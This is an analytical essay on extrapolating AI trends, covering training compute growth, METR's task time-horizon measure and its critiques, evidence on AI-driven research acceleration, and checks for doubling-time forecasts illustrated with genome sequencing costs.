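OpenAI's worked examples show where the growth came from. AlexNet's developers used two graphics processors (GPUs) for five or six days. A few years later, researchers at Google used 800 GPUs for 28 days on Neural Architecture Search, a project to automate the design of neural networks. The later project used about 5,400 times as much compute. Using more chips accounted for a factor of 400, longer training for a factor of five, and faster chips for a factor of only 2.7.

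Google did not need to become 400 times richer to do this. It could devote more of its existing resources to a single experiment. The compute for a developer's largest training run can be written as

compute = budget × share spent on the run × operations per dollar

The share of a laboratory's budget spent on its largest run can grow very quickly while it is small, but it cannot exceed 100%. A laboratory that starts at 0.01% can raise the share tenfold a year for only four years. After that, compute can grow only as fast as the budget and the number of operations a dollar buys. If each year the budget doubles and a dollar buys 50% more operations, compute triples annually. On a logarithmic chart, the first four years would show no sign of the coming slowdown.

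In OpenAI's post, Amodei and Hernandez wrote that absolute limits remained far away, because the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. But going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes fewer than 18 doublings. At the 2018 pace, one training run would need the world's entire annual hardware budget in about five years, or six if compute per dollar doubled every two years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) raised the question of affordability within two months of the post.

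Lohn and Musser assumed that a petaflop/s-day cost about $450, the price of renting Google's AI chips and running them at full speed. They then compared the cost of the largest training run on the trend line with the costs of some famous projects.

| Date | Cost of the largest run, if the trend continued |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
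| May 2023 | $13 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion, a year of the Apollo programme at the same share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | The entire annual output of the United States |

Cheaper computing would hardly have prolonged the trend. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass US output in November 2026 instead of June, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. The supply of chips set an even earlier limit, because by December 2025 a single run would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser's count of those chips was rough, but ten times as many would have delayed the date by only a year. When a trend is this fast, a forecaster can predict fairly well when it will end, even with a poor estimate of the limit.

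They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, if it had not already, and that growth would probably slow rather than stop. Both predictions were right. They also expected future progress to depend much more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, but those increases continued. Elon Musk's company xAI used about 1,600 times as much compute to train Grok 4, released in 2025, as was used to train GPT-3.

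Lohn and Musser also estimated GPT-4's compute without using the trend. They assumed that the model would be 100 times larger than GPT-3 and used a formula relating a model's size to the compute needed to train it. Their result, at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, is within a factor of two of Epoch AI's later estimate. This was partly luck, since the assumed size was a guess. They also did not predict when the model would appear.

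### Slower growth that is still exponential

A larger dataset helps explain why the 2018 trend was so steep. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems and finds that the compute used to train ordinary ones had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010. Around 2015, large companies began training a group of much bigger systems, including DeepMind's Go programs. Compute for this group started about 100 times higher and doubled every 9.9 months.

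OpenAI had drawn a single line through both groups, so the jump from one to the other looked like steady rapid growth. Lyzhov's comparison began after the jump and gave a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that they first sorted the systems by intuition and justified the division afterwards. They had only 16 large systems and warned that the apparent slowdown among them might be noise.

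The next table extends each trend to GPT-4's release.

| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast for March 2023, operations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, starting from AlphaGo Zero | 3.4 months | 8 × 10^28 | 4,000 times too high |
| OpenAI's, on Lohn and Musser's line | 3.4 months | 1.7 × 10^27 | 80 times too high |
| Sevilla and colleagues', large systems | 9.9 months | 2 × 10^24 | 10 times too low |
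| Lyzhov's, starting from GPT-3 | Over 24 months | Under 8 × 10^23 | At least 25 times too low |

Extrapolating the slow trends also failed. After little more than a year, the line for large systems was too low by a factor of ten, so replacing the 2018 trend with the slowest recent one would have been a mistake.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth means doubling every 5.2 months. Over five years, it multiplies compute by about 3,000, compared with 200,000 at the 2018 rate. Spending on this compute grows 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar, measured since 2023, improves by 49% a year. Multiplying these two rates gives slightly more than fivefold growth.

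Under the affordability test, this trend could last longer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the largest run will cost $1 trillion around 2031 and more than the present annual output of the United States about three years later. The current pace therefore cannot last either, unless AI greatly enlarges the economy, but money alone does not rule out several more years of it.

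### Chips, power and money in 2026

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into one unit.

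Developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it, just as early researchers took a larger share of their companies' budgets. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share will reach about 80% within five years. They could then keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year.

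Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts that spending at nearly $700 billion this year for the biggest cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that by the third quarter of 2026, five of these companies would together invest more than their operations earned in cash, which would require them to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

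Electricity is a further constraint, partly because a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity tripled every year until 2030, OpenAI alone would need about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the entire United States. OpenAI forecasts a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027, which implies somewhat slower growth than tripling every year.

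Training runs have also become longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop at around nine months, which the largest runs would reach in about 2027. A developer planning a longer run would usually do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

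### The newest models have no public estimates

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether compute for the largest training runs is still growing fivefold a year. Since early 2025, Epoch AI has had limited data on closed models, whose developers keep the details secret. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's test scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering, and many of the newest models are reasoning models.

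The largest training run with a public estimate in Epoch AI's summary is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If growth had continued at fivefold a year, the record in November 2026 would be about 4 × 10^27. A run of that size was physically possible. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that data center's monthly capacity. At 20 such runs a month, it would need about ten months to perform 4 × 10^27 operations, and a data center twice as powerful would need about five.

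OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in its first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The total compute also depends on how long the chips ran and how fully the developers used them.

Even with complete data, the trend would depend on which models are counted. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while fivefold annual growth in the largest runs implies a factor of more than 50. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that extra training on reasoning, after the main phase, improved a smaller model more efficiently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed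 about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, each roughly 100 times larger than the last. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because the easy gains from reasoning training would soon run out, but there is no public compute total for Astra to check this against.

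## The length of tasks AI systems can complete

Many forecasts are about what AI models will be able to do, rather than how much compute developers will use to train them. The best-known measure of AI capabilities, from the research nonprofit METR, is the length of the tasks a system can complete. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Systems have since improved faster than that, and the best ones now succeed at so many of METR's tasks that it can no longer measure their limits reliably.

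### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times as fast takes a programmer eight hours, and the longest tasks take 30 hours.

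They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without timings, researchers estimated the length. Each AI system then attempted every task about eight times. After scoring each attempt as a success or a failure, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each system's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

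Here p is the probability that the system succeeds at a task of length t, and β measures how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so METR calls h the system's 50% time horizon. A system with a horizon of one hour and a typical slope would succeed at about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The curve's S-shape describes how one system's success rate changes with task length, so it isn't evidence about whether progress over the years will level off.

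Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. They extended the line to a horizon of 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, and got a central estimate of mid-2029 for when systems would reach it. If the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 continued, the date would probably fall in 2027.

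A one-hour horizon means that a system can replace an hour of human labour with a 50% chance of success, not that it can work for an hour. AI systems usually finish a task much faster than people do, as one of the paper's main authors points out in a list of common misreadings published by METR.

### Whose hours, and on which tasks?

Human time is a convenient measure of difficulty because people understand it and, unlike a test score, it has no upper limit. But the result depends on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues also tried AI systems on a small set of problems in METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, and the systems performed about as well as expected from the contractors' times. A horizon measured in the maintainers' hours would therefore be 5 to 18 times shorter. At the seven-month pace, that difference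 of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings would delay the one-month mark by 16 to 29 months. The doubling time would stay the same as long as the ratio between the two groups' times stayed constant.

The choice of tasks matters even more. METR began testing other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). According to METR's list of misreadings, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The growth rate can also depend on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, another collection of programming problems, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for systems from 2024. They suspect that the time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench problems were too low, which would exaggerate the growth.

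Even within METR's collection, multiplying the human time by the same factor can raise a task's difficulty by different amounts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with its length, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of length. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A system's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's model predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's did, and it changed the horizon estimates most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

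They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Their finding matters for forecasts because the relation between length and difficulty could flatten again, or steepen, among tasks longer than any METR had used. Growth in the horizon could then suddenly speed up or slow down even if ability kept improving steadily.

### Three doubling times from one table

In January 2026, METR (2026) updated its set of tasks, which now numbers 228, and measured the systems again. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR believes the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so part of this change is due to the test itself.

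The new table gives three doubling times, depending on where the data start. Increasing Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 167 hours would take a 31-fold increase, or almost exactly five doublings. If we count from the model's release in November 2025, the three doubling times give very different dates for reaching 167 hours.

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon of 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Early February 2027 |
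| Since 2023 | 131 days | Early September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Late July 2028 |

The choice of window moves the forecast date of the one-month mark by almost 18 months, even though all three forecasts assume exponential growth and start from the same system. An error in the starting value matters much less. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the success curves of recent systems too shallow and so inflated their horizons. The correction lowered these horizons by up to 20%, which delays the forecasts by only one month at the fastest pace and two at the slowest.

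The doubling times differ because progress sped up around 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems step by step. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. A similar argument applies to training compute, which grew fast early on partly because the largest runs took a growing share of the budget. The predicted slowdown is a reason to doubt that the 89-day pace will last, though its date is a guess.

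The slowdown had not appeared by the spring. At the three doubling times in the table, the best horizon in April 2026 would have been about 15, 11 or 9 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, was at least 16 hours. This is only weak evidence for the fastest pace, because the estimate for a single system could be off by a factor of two or more in either direction. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* lists METR's doubling times as of the summer, based on 26 systems, as about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023, both slightly shorter than in January.

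### Four curves that fit equally well

All these dates assume exponential growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis from 2026, tests this assumption by fitting four curves to the same data. Each curve describes how AI systems' ability changes over time, on a scale where a steady rise means exponential growth in the horizon. All four curves fit about equally well but give widely different forecasts.

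| Growth in ability | Growth in the horizon | One month, mean date | 125 years, mean date | 125 years, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | Faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
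| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The exponential version has a doubling time of 4.3 months, about the same as METR's for data since 2023, but its date for month-long tasks is a year later than the one in the previous table. The most likely explanation is that the reanalysis counts all of the roughly 730 hours in a month instead of only the 167 working hours.

The three curves that keep rising predict dates for a one-month horizon that differ by ten months, and dates for a 125-year horizon that differ by two and a half years. The saturating curve fits as well as the others because a ceiling can't be identified from early data. The reanalysis also included a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the one set by the starting assumptions, so they contain almost no information about whether such a date exists.

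A METR researcher replied to the post that the record of older systems, going back to GPT-2, would probably favour exponential or slightly faster growth. When the reanalysis included those systems, the four curves still fitted about equally well. A bend in the record around 2024 was hard to fit with any single smooth curve.

The choice of statistical model also affects estimates of present abilities, especially at higher success rates. For Opus 4.5, METR's original method gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. The reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about five minutes for tasks chosen at random, because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length. A statistician who works with METR used a different Bayesian model and got about twice METR's figures. A company that needs a system to succeed 80% of the time therefore has much less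 reliable evidence than the chart of 50% horizons suggests.

### A logistic curve with a ceiling of about three hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, the newest from November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve, growth had already begun to slow. They claimed only that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

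METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. But METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared errors in the raw times. With raw times, an error of 10% on a system with a horizon of 160 minutes is 16 minutes, which adds 256 to the sum of squared errors. If the curve gives GPT-2 a horizon 100 times too long, the error is only about three minutes and adds 11. A raw-time fit therefore depends almost entirely on the few systems with the longest horizons, and the earlier doublings have little influence. Fitting logarithms gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, which suits measurements that could be off by a factor, such as two, in either direction.

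Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR minimised a different quantity.

They do not state the curve's ceiling, but a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. In the data they used, the best systems released around June 2025 had horizons of between one and a half and two hours, and their curve has a typical error of about five minutes. Its value at the inflection point, around June 2025, must therefore be around 100 minutes, so its ceiling is near 200 minutes (3 hours 20 minutes). Before they published, METR had already estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, though with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

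The next table compares this ceiling with two exponential forecasts. Both start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025 and was the best system when METR first published its trend.

| Forecast | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | Below 3.3 hours | Below 3.3 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.2 hours | 3.9 hours |
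| Doubling every four months | 7 hours | 10 hours |
| METR's estimate | About 12 hours | At least 16 hours |

The logistic forecast, which assumed an eventual plateau, was too low by a factor of almost four for Opus 4.6 and about five for Mythos Preview. The forecast of a doubling every seven months was only slightly more accurate over this short period, since both predicted slower growth than METR later measured. In 2025, METR had mentioned a possible doubling time of four months, based on only a few systems. That forecast was also too low, but much closer.

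Ge and colleagues also built a model in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for reasoning. They placed the first curve's inflection point in November 2024 and the second's in June 2026. The idea is plausible because a long exponential trend can consist of successive S-curves. The model plateaus later than the simple logistic curve, but its forecast stayed close to METR's original trend until July 2026, so it too was much too low by the spring.

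### The case for extending the line

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, made a well-known case for extrapolation in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He compared people who dismissed AI progress with those who dismissed the early growth of COVID-19, and argued that it would be surprising if such consistent improvement suddenly stopped. He predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026.

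On METR's measure, this forecast came true early. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview comfortably passed eight hours in the spring. But this is a narrower success than his wording suggests, because an eight-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time at self-contained tasks that take a person eight hours. A full day's work, in the usual sense, requires more reliability than that.

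Forecasters who followed the trend have more often been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her 14 January forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Less than two months later, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, she considered the forecast much too conservative. By May, Mythos Preview had passed her 20th percentile, with more than seven months of the year left.

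Extrapolation also has a statistical advantage here because the horizons grew about 3,300-fold from GPT-2 to o3. The METR author argues in the list of misreadings that the slope would be almost the same whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds. Errors that affect every system equally, such as timings from slow contractors, don't change the slope at all. METR is therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any one system's horizon.

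This protects the forecast against some errors, but not against a change in the pace of progress or an error that grows with task length, either of which would change the slope. The lengths of most of the longest tasks are estimated rather than timed, so METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if those estimates are systematically too high or too low.

### Few long tasks, and tidy ones

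In 2025 the horizons of the best systems rose through the range of one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, points out that METR's original collection had only 14 tasks of that length. Many of them were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, which AI developers were training their models to solve anyway. With so few tasks, solving one or two more could raise a system's horizon considerably.

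The post also suggests that METR's logistic success curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same trend. The employee's simpler explanation was that the horizon grows exponentially because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length and the share that the best systems complete has been rising at a roughly constant rate.

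How fast progress appears depends on the unit. According to a comment on the post, o3 scored 66% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 70% and Opus 4.5 75%. Those scores rise slowly and steadily, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. Human time is still the better unit for many economic questions, since an employer pays roughly twice as much for two hours of work as for one. But a system with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable.

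Critics also object that the tasks are too tidy. They come with complete instructions, require no cooperation with other people, and have results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Systems did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but performance improved at a similar pace on both. Even the messier tasks were tidier than most real work, so the test could not establish whether the same is true of ordinary jobs.

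OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. It reports how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks on their own, grouped by how long a person would need. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on OpenAI's own work in October. By then, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks.

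In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The evidence for slow growth is weaker at 50% success. If METR's type of success curve also applies to OpenAI's tasks, the 50% horizon rose from roughly 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. This estimate rests on two data points per month and estimated task lengths. Even so, the horizon was far below METR's, though it grew at a fairly similar pace.

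With a five-month doubling time, a two-hour horizon would reach 167 hours in a little under three years, around the summer of 2029 instead of 2027. Which work OpenAI could hand over to its agents by then would depend on the kind of task as well as its length. In October, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

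METR itself warns against some inferences from the time horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, and measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work a company can automate. A system that fails half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so people need longer to find and fix each mistake. The measure becomes ambiguous for very long horizons, because people usually do a three-year project with colleagues and regular feedback from a manager, and METR's original tasks included neither.

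### Will growth become faster than exponential?

A system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If researchers ever build one, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. This argument does not determine when the acceleration would begin or how strong it would be.

The AI Futures Project, whose leaders produced the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding. Its model includes a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Changing this parameter alone can move the forecast from 2028 to 2050, according to METR's list of misreadings.

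Small changes in the doubling time can shift a forecast by years. As a simplified example, suppose the horizon starts at 320 minutes in November 2025, the first doubling takes four months, and the threshold is 125 working years of 2,000 hours each, about 15.5 doublings away. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches the threshold in early 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches the threshold in mid-2028 and becomes infinite the following spring. If each takes 5% longer, it reaches the threshold in mid-2033. After the first two doublings, the three curves would differ by only a few weeks, too little to detect in data this noisy.

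Direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research would be a reason to expect acceleration. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with access to the company's internal data tried to measure this effect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but considered this share very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

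The result depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks this argument fails once internal models are included. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

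Even if the figure is right, one speed-up is not enough to make growth faster than exponential in the long run. Nguyen and Fithian found that a general ability score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of METR's horizons. If Anthropic's index does the same, doubling the pace of progress would halve the horizon's doubling time, say from four months to two, and growth would then be exponential again at the new rate. For the horizon to head towards infinity, the pace would have to keep rising, with each generation of AI speeding up research more than the last. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

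### Near the end of the scale

To locate a system's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the system fails many of them. The January 2026 collection had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that came close. In March 2026, METR examined how much this affected its estimate for Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval around the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and reasonable changes to the analysis gave quite different central estimates.

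| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Oddly, giving the system credit for more successes in the second row lowers its horizon by a quarter. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed at very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently. Because there are few long tasks to constrain the curve, a gentler slope moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Errors in task lengths probably raise the estimate too. People misjudge or mistime tasks in both directions, but the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR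 has overestimated.

These estimates are all above the 3.3-hour ceiling of Ge and colleagues' logistic curve. But the difference between 5 hours 20 minutes and 12 hours is more than one doubling, or three to five months of progress at recent rates.

The problem got worse with the next systems. METR's regularly updated chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, and METR considers measurements above that level with the same tasks unreliable. In June it did not regard its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust either. From then on, the chart could not distinguish a system with a horizon of 20 hours from one with 60, so it could not show whether growth was speeding up, holding steady or slowing down, and a plateau in the published numbers would not have been evidence of a slowdown.

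METR released a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but AI systems remained weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked the systems to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

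These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. Developers can train a model by trial and error on coding or mathematics because a program can check the answers. In those fields, the trend continued after METR added longer tasks. There is no similarly quick way to check a choice of research direction. If months-long projects consist mostly of work that a program can check, extending the trend may give a reasonable date for automating them. If they depend on judgment, the horizon could pass 167 hours on METR's tasks well before AI systems can do a researcher's month of work.

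## Checks for a forecast made from doubling-time data

Nobody knows yet whether the trend in time horizons will continue, but a forecaster can still find out how much a doubling time is worth before relying on it. These seven checks, done in order, would have caught most of the errors in the earlier cases:

1. Fix the measure and the rule for which data count before fitting anything.
2. Plot the growth rate over time to see whether it is drifting.
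3. Backtest from several cut-off dates, against a no-change forecast and a longer-run trend.
4. Fit several functional forms and report how far apart their forecasts are.
5. Take the prediction interval from past forecast errors, not from the closeness of the fit.
6. Work out which inputs must grow, and whether they can.
7. Name a date and an observation that would show the forecast to be wrong.

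The cost of sequencing a human genome is a good test of the procedure. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) published this cost for more than twenty years, using reports from the laboratories it funds. It was about $95 million in September 2001 and $525 in 2022, according to DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*.

### Fix the measure first

A forecaster who chooses a measure after seeing the results can pick the one with the most striking trend. Even an official series can involve a choice of measure. NHGRI publishes a cost per megabase (a million letters of DNA) and a cost per genome. It calculates the cost per genome from the cost per megabase by assuming that a genome has 3,000 megabases and that laboratories must read each part several times to assemble it reliably. Older machines needed six reads of each part, while newer ones, which read shorter fragments,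 need 30.

The sequencing laboratories switched machines in January 2008. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost per megabase fell 26-fold, while the cost per genome fell only fivefold. Both figures are correct, but the cost per genome is the better measure for forecasting when sequencing a person's genome will become affordable.

The NHGRI series gives estimates of the cost of sequencing a human genome, not prices. The laboratories sequenced few whole human genomes before 2011, as Kris Wetterstrand, who maintains the series, and Jonathan LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. They compare the October 2005 estimate of $13.8 million with the dog genome project, which cost around $30 million in total for a genome of about the same size. The series also leaves out the cost of quality control and most of the analysis. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of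 DNA sequencing* (2023) notes that the figures are not adjusted for inflation, which matters little when costs fall more than 100,000-fold.

Copying errors in the data can distort a forecast. In Wetterstrand and LoTempio's table, three extra values in the cost-per-genome column in 2016 shift every later value down three rows. The table lists $4,046 per genome for May 2016, but the cost per megabase for that month implies about $1,170. Multiplying the cost per megabase by 90,000 (3,000 megabases read 30 times) gives the right figures from 2016 onwards.

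### Plot the pace as well as the total

Totals respond slowly when growth rates change. A chart of growth rates would have shown, about twenty years before the totals did, that von Foerster's population curve was failing.

Sequencing a genome cost about $3.06 million in January 2008 and $7,666 in January 2012, a 400-fold fall, or a halving every 5.6 months on average. But the cost fell 13-fold in the first year, fivefold in the second, 2.2-fold in the third and 2.7-fold in the fourth. A forecaster could have seen at the time that no single halving time described this period well.

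A change in a trend's pace is a reason to look for the cause. Here the cause was the switch to new machines, which NHGRI identifies as the point when the cost began to fall much faster than Moore's law. A laboratory can make that switch only once, and further progress then depends on improving the new machines or waiting for their replacements. The next large drop came in 2015, when the cost fell from $4,211 in April to $1,363 in July. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute it to a system that ran many sequencing instruments in parallel and used nearly the same chemistry as before.

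The first of these drops took about four years, from October 2007 to October 2011, and the second took three months. Together they account for about two thirds of all the halvings between 2001 and 2022. Progress was slow or absent for most of the remaining time, so an average halving time for the whole series matches the actual pace in hardly any part of it.

### Backtest from more than one date

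A backtest shows how the method would have performed, but one starting date is not enough. The next table shows forecasts from three starting dates, each extending the average pace of the previous four years for another four. It also includes a forecast of no change and one that extends the average pace since September 2001.

| Last data | Forecast for | No change | Four-year trend | Trend since 2001 | Actual cost |
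|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | October 2011 | $7.1 million | $1.3 million | $1.3 million | $7,743 |
| January 2012 | January 2016 | $7,666 | $19 | $199 | About $1,200 |
| October 2015 | October 2019 | $1,245 | $200 | $51 | About $700 |

The forecast from the four-year trend was 164 times too high in the first case, about 60 times too low in the second, and about 3.5 times too low in the third. The new machines caused the first two errors. The forecast from 2007 could not include them, and the forecast from 2012 assumed that their one-off effect would repeat.

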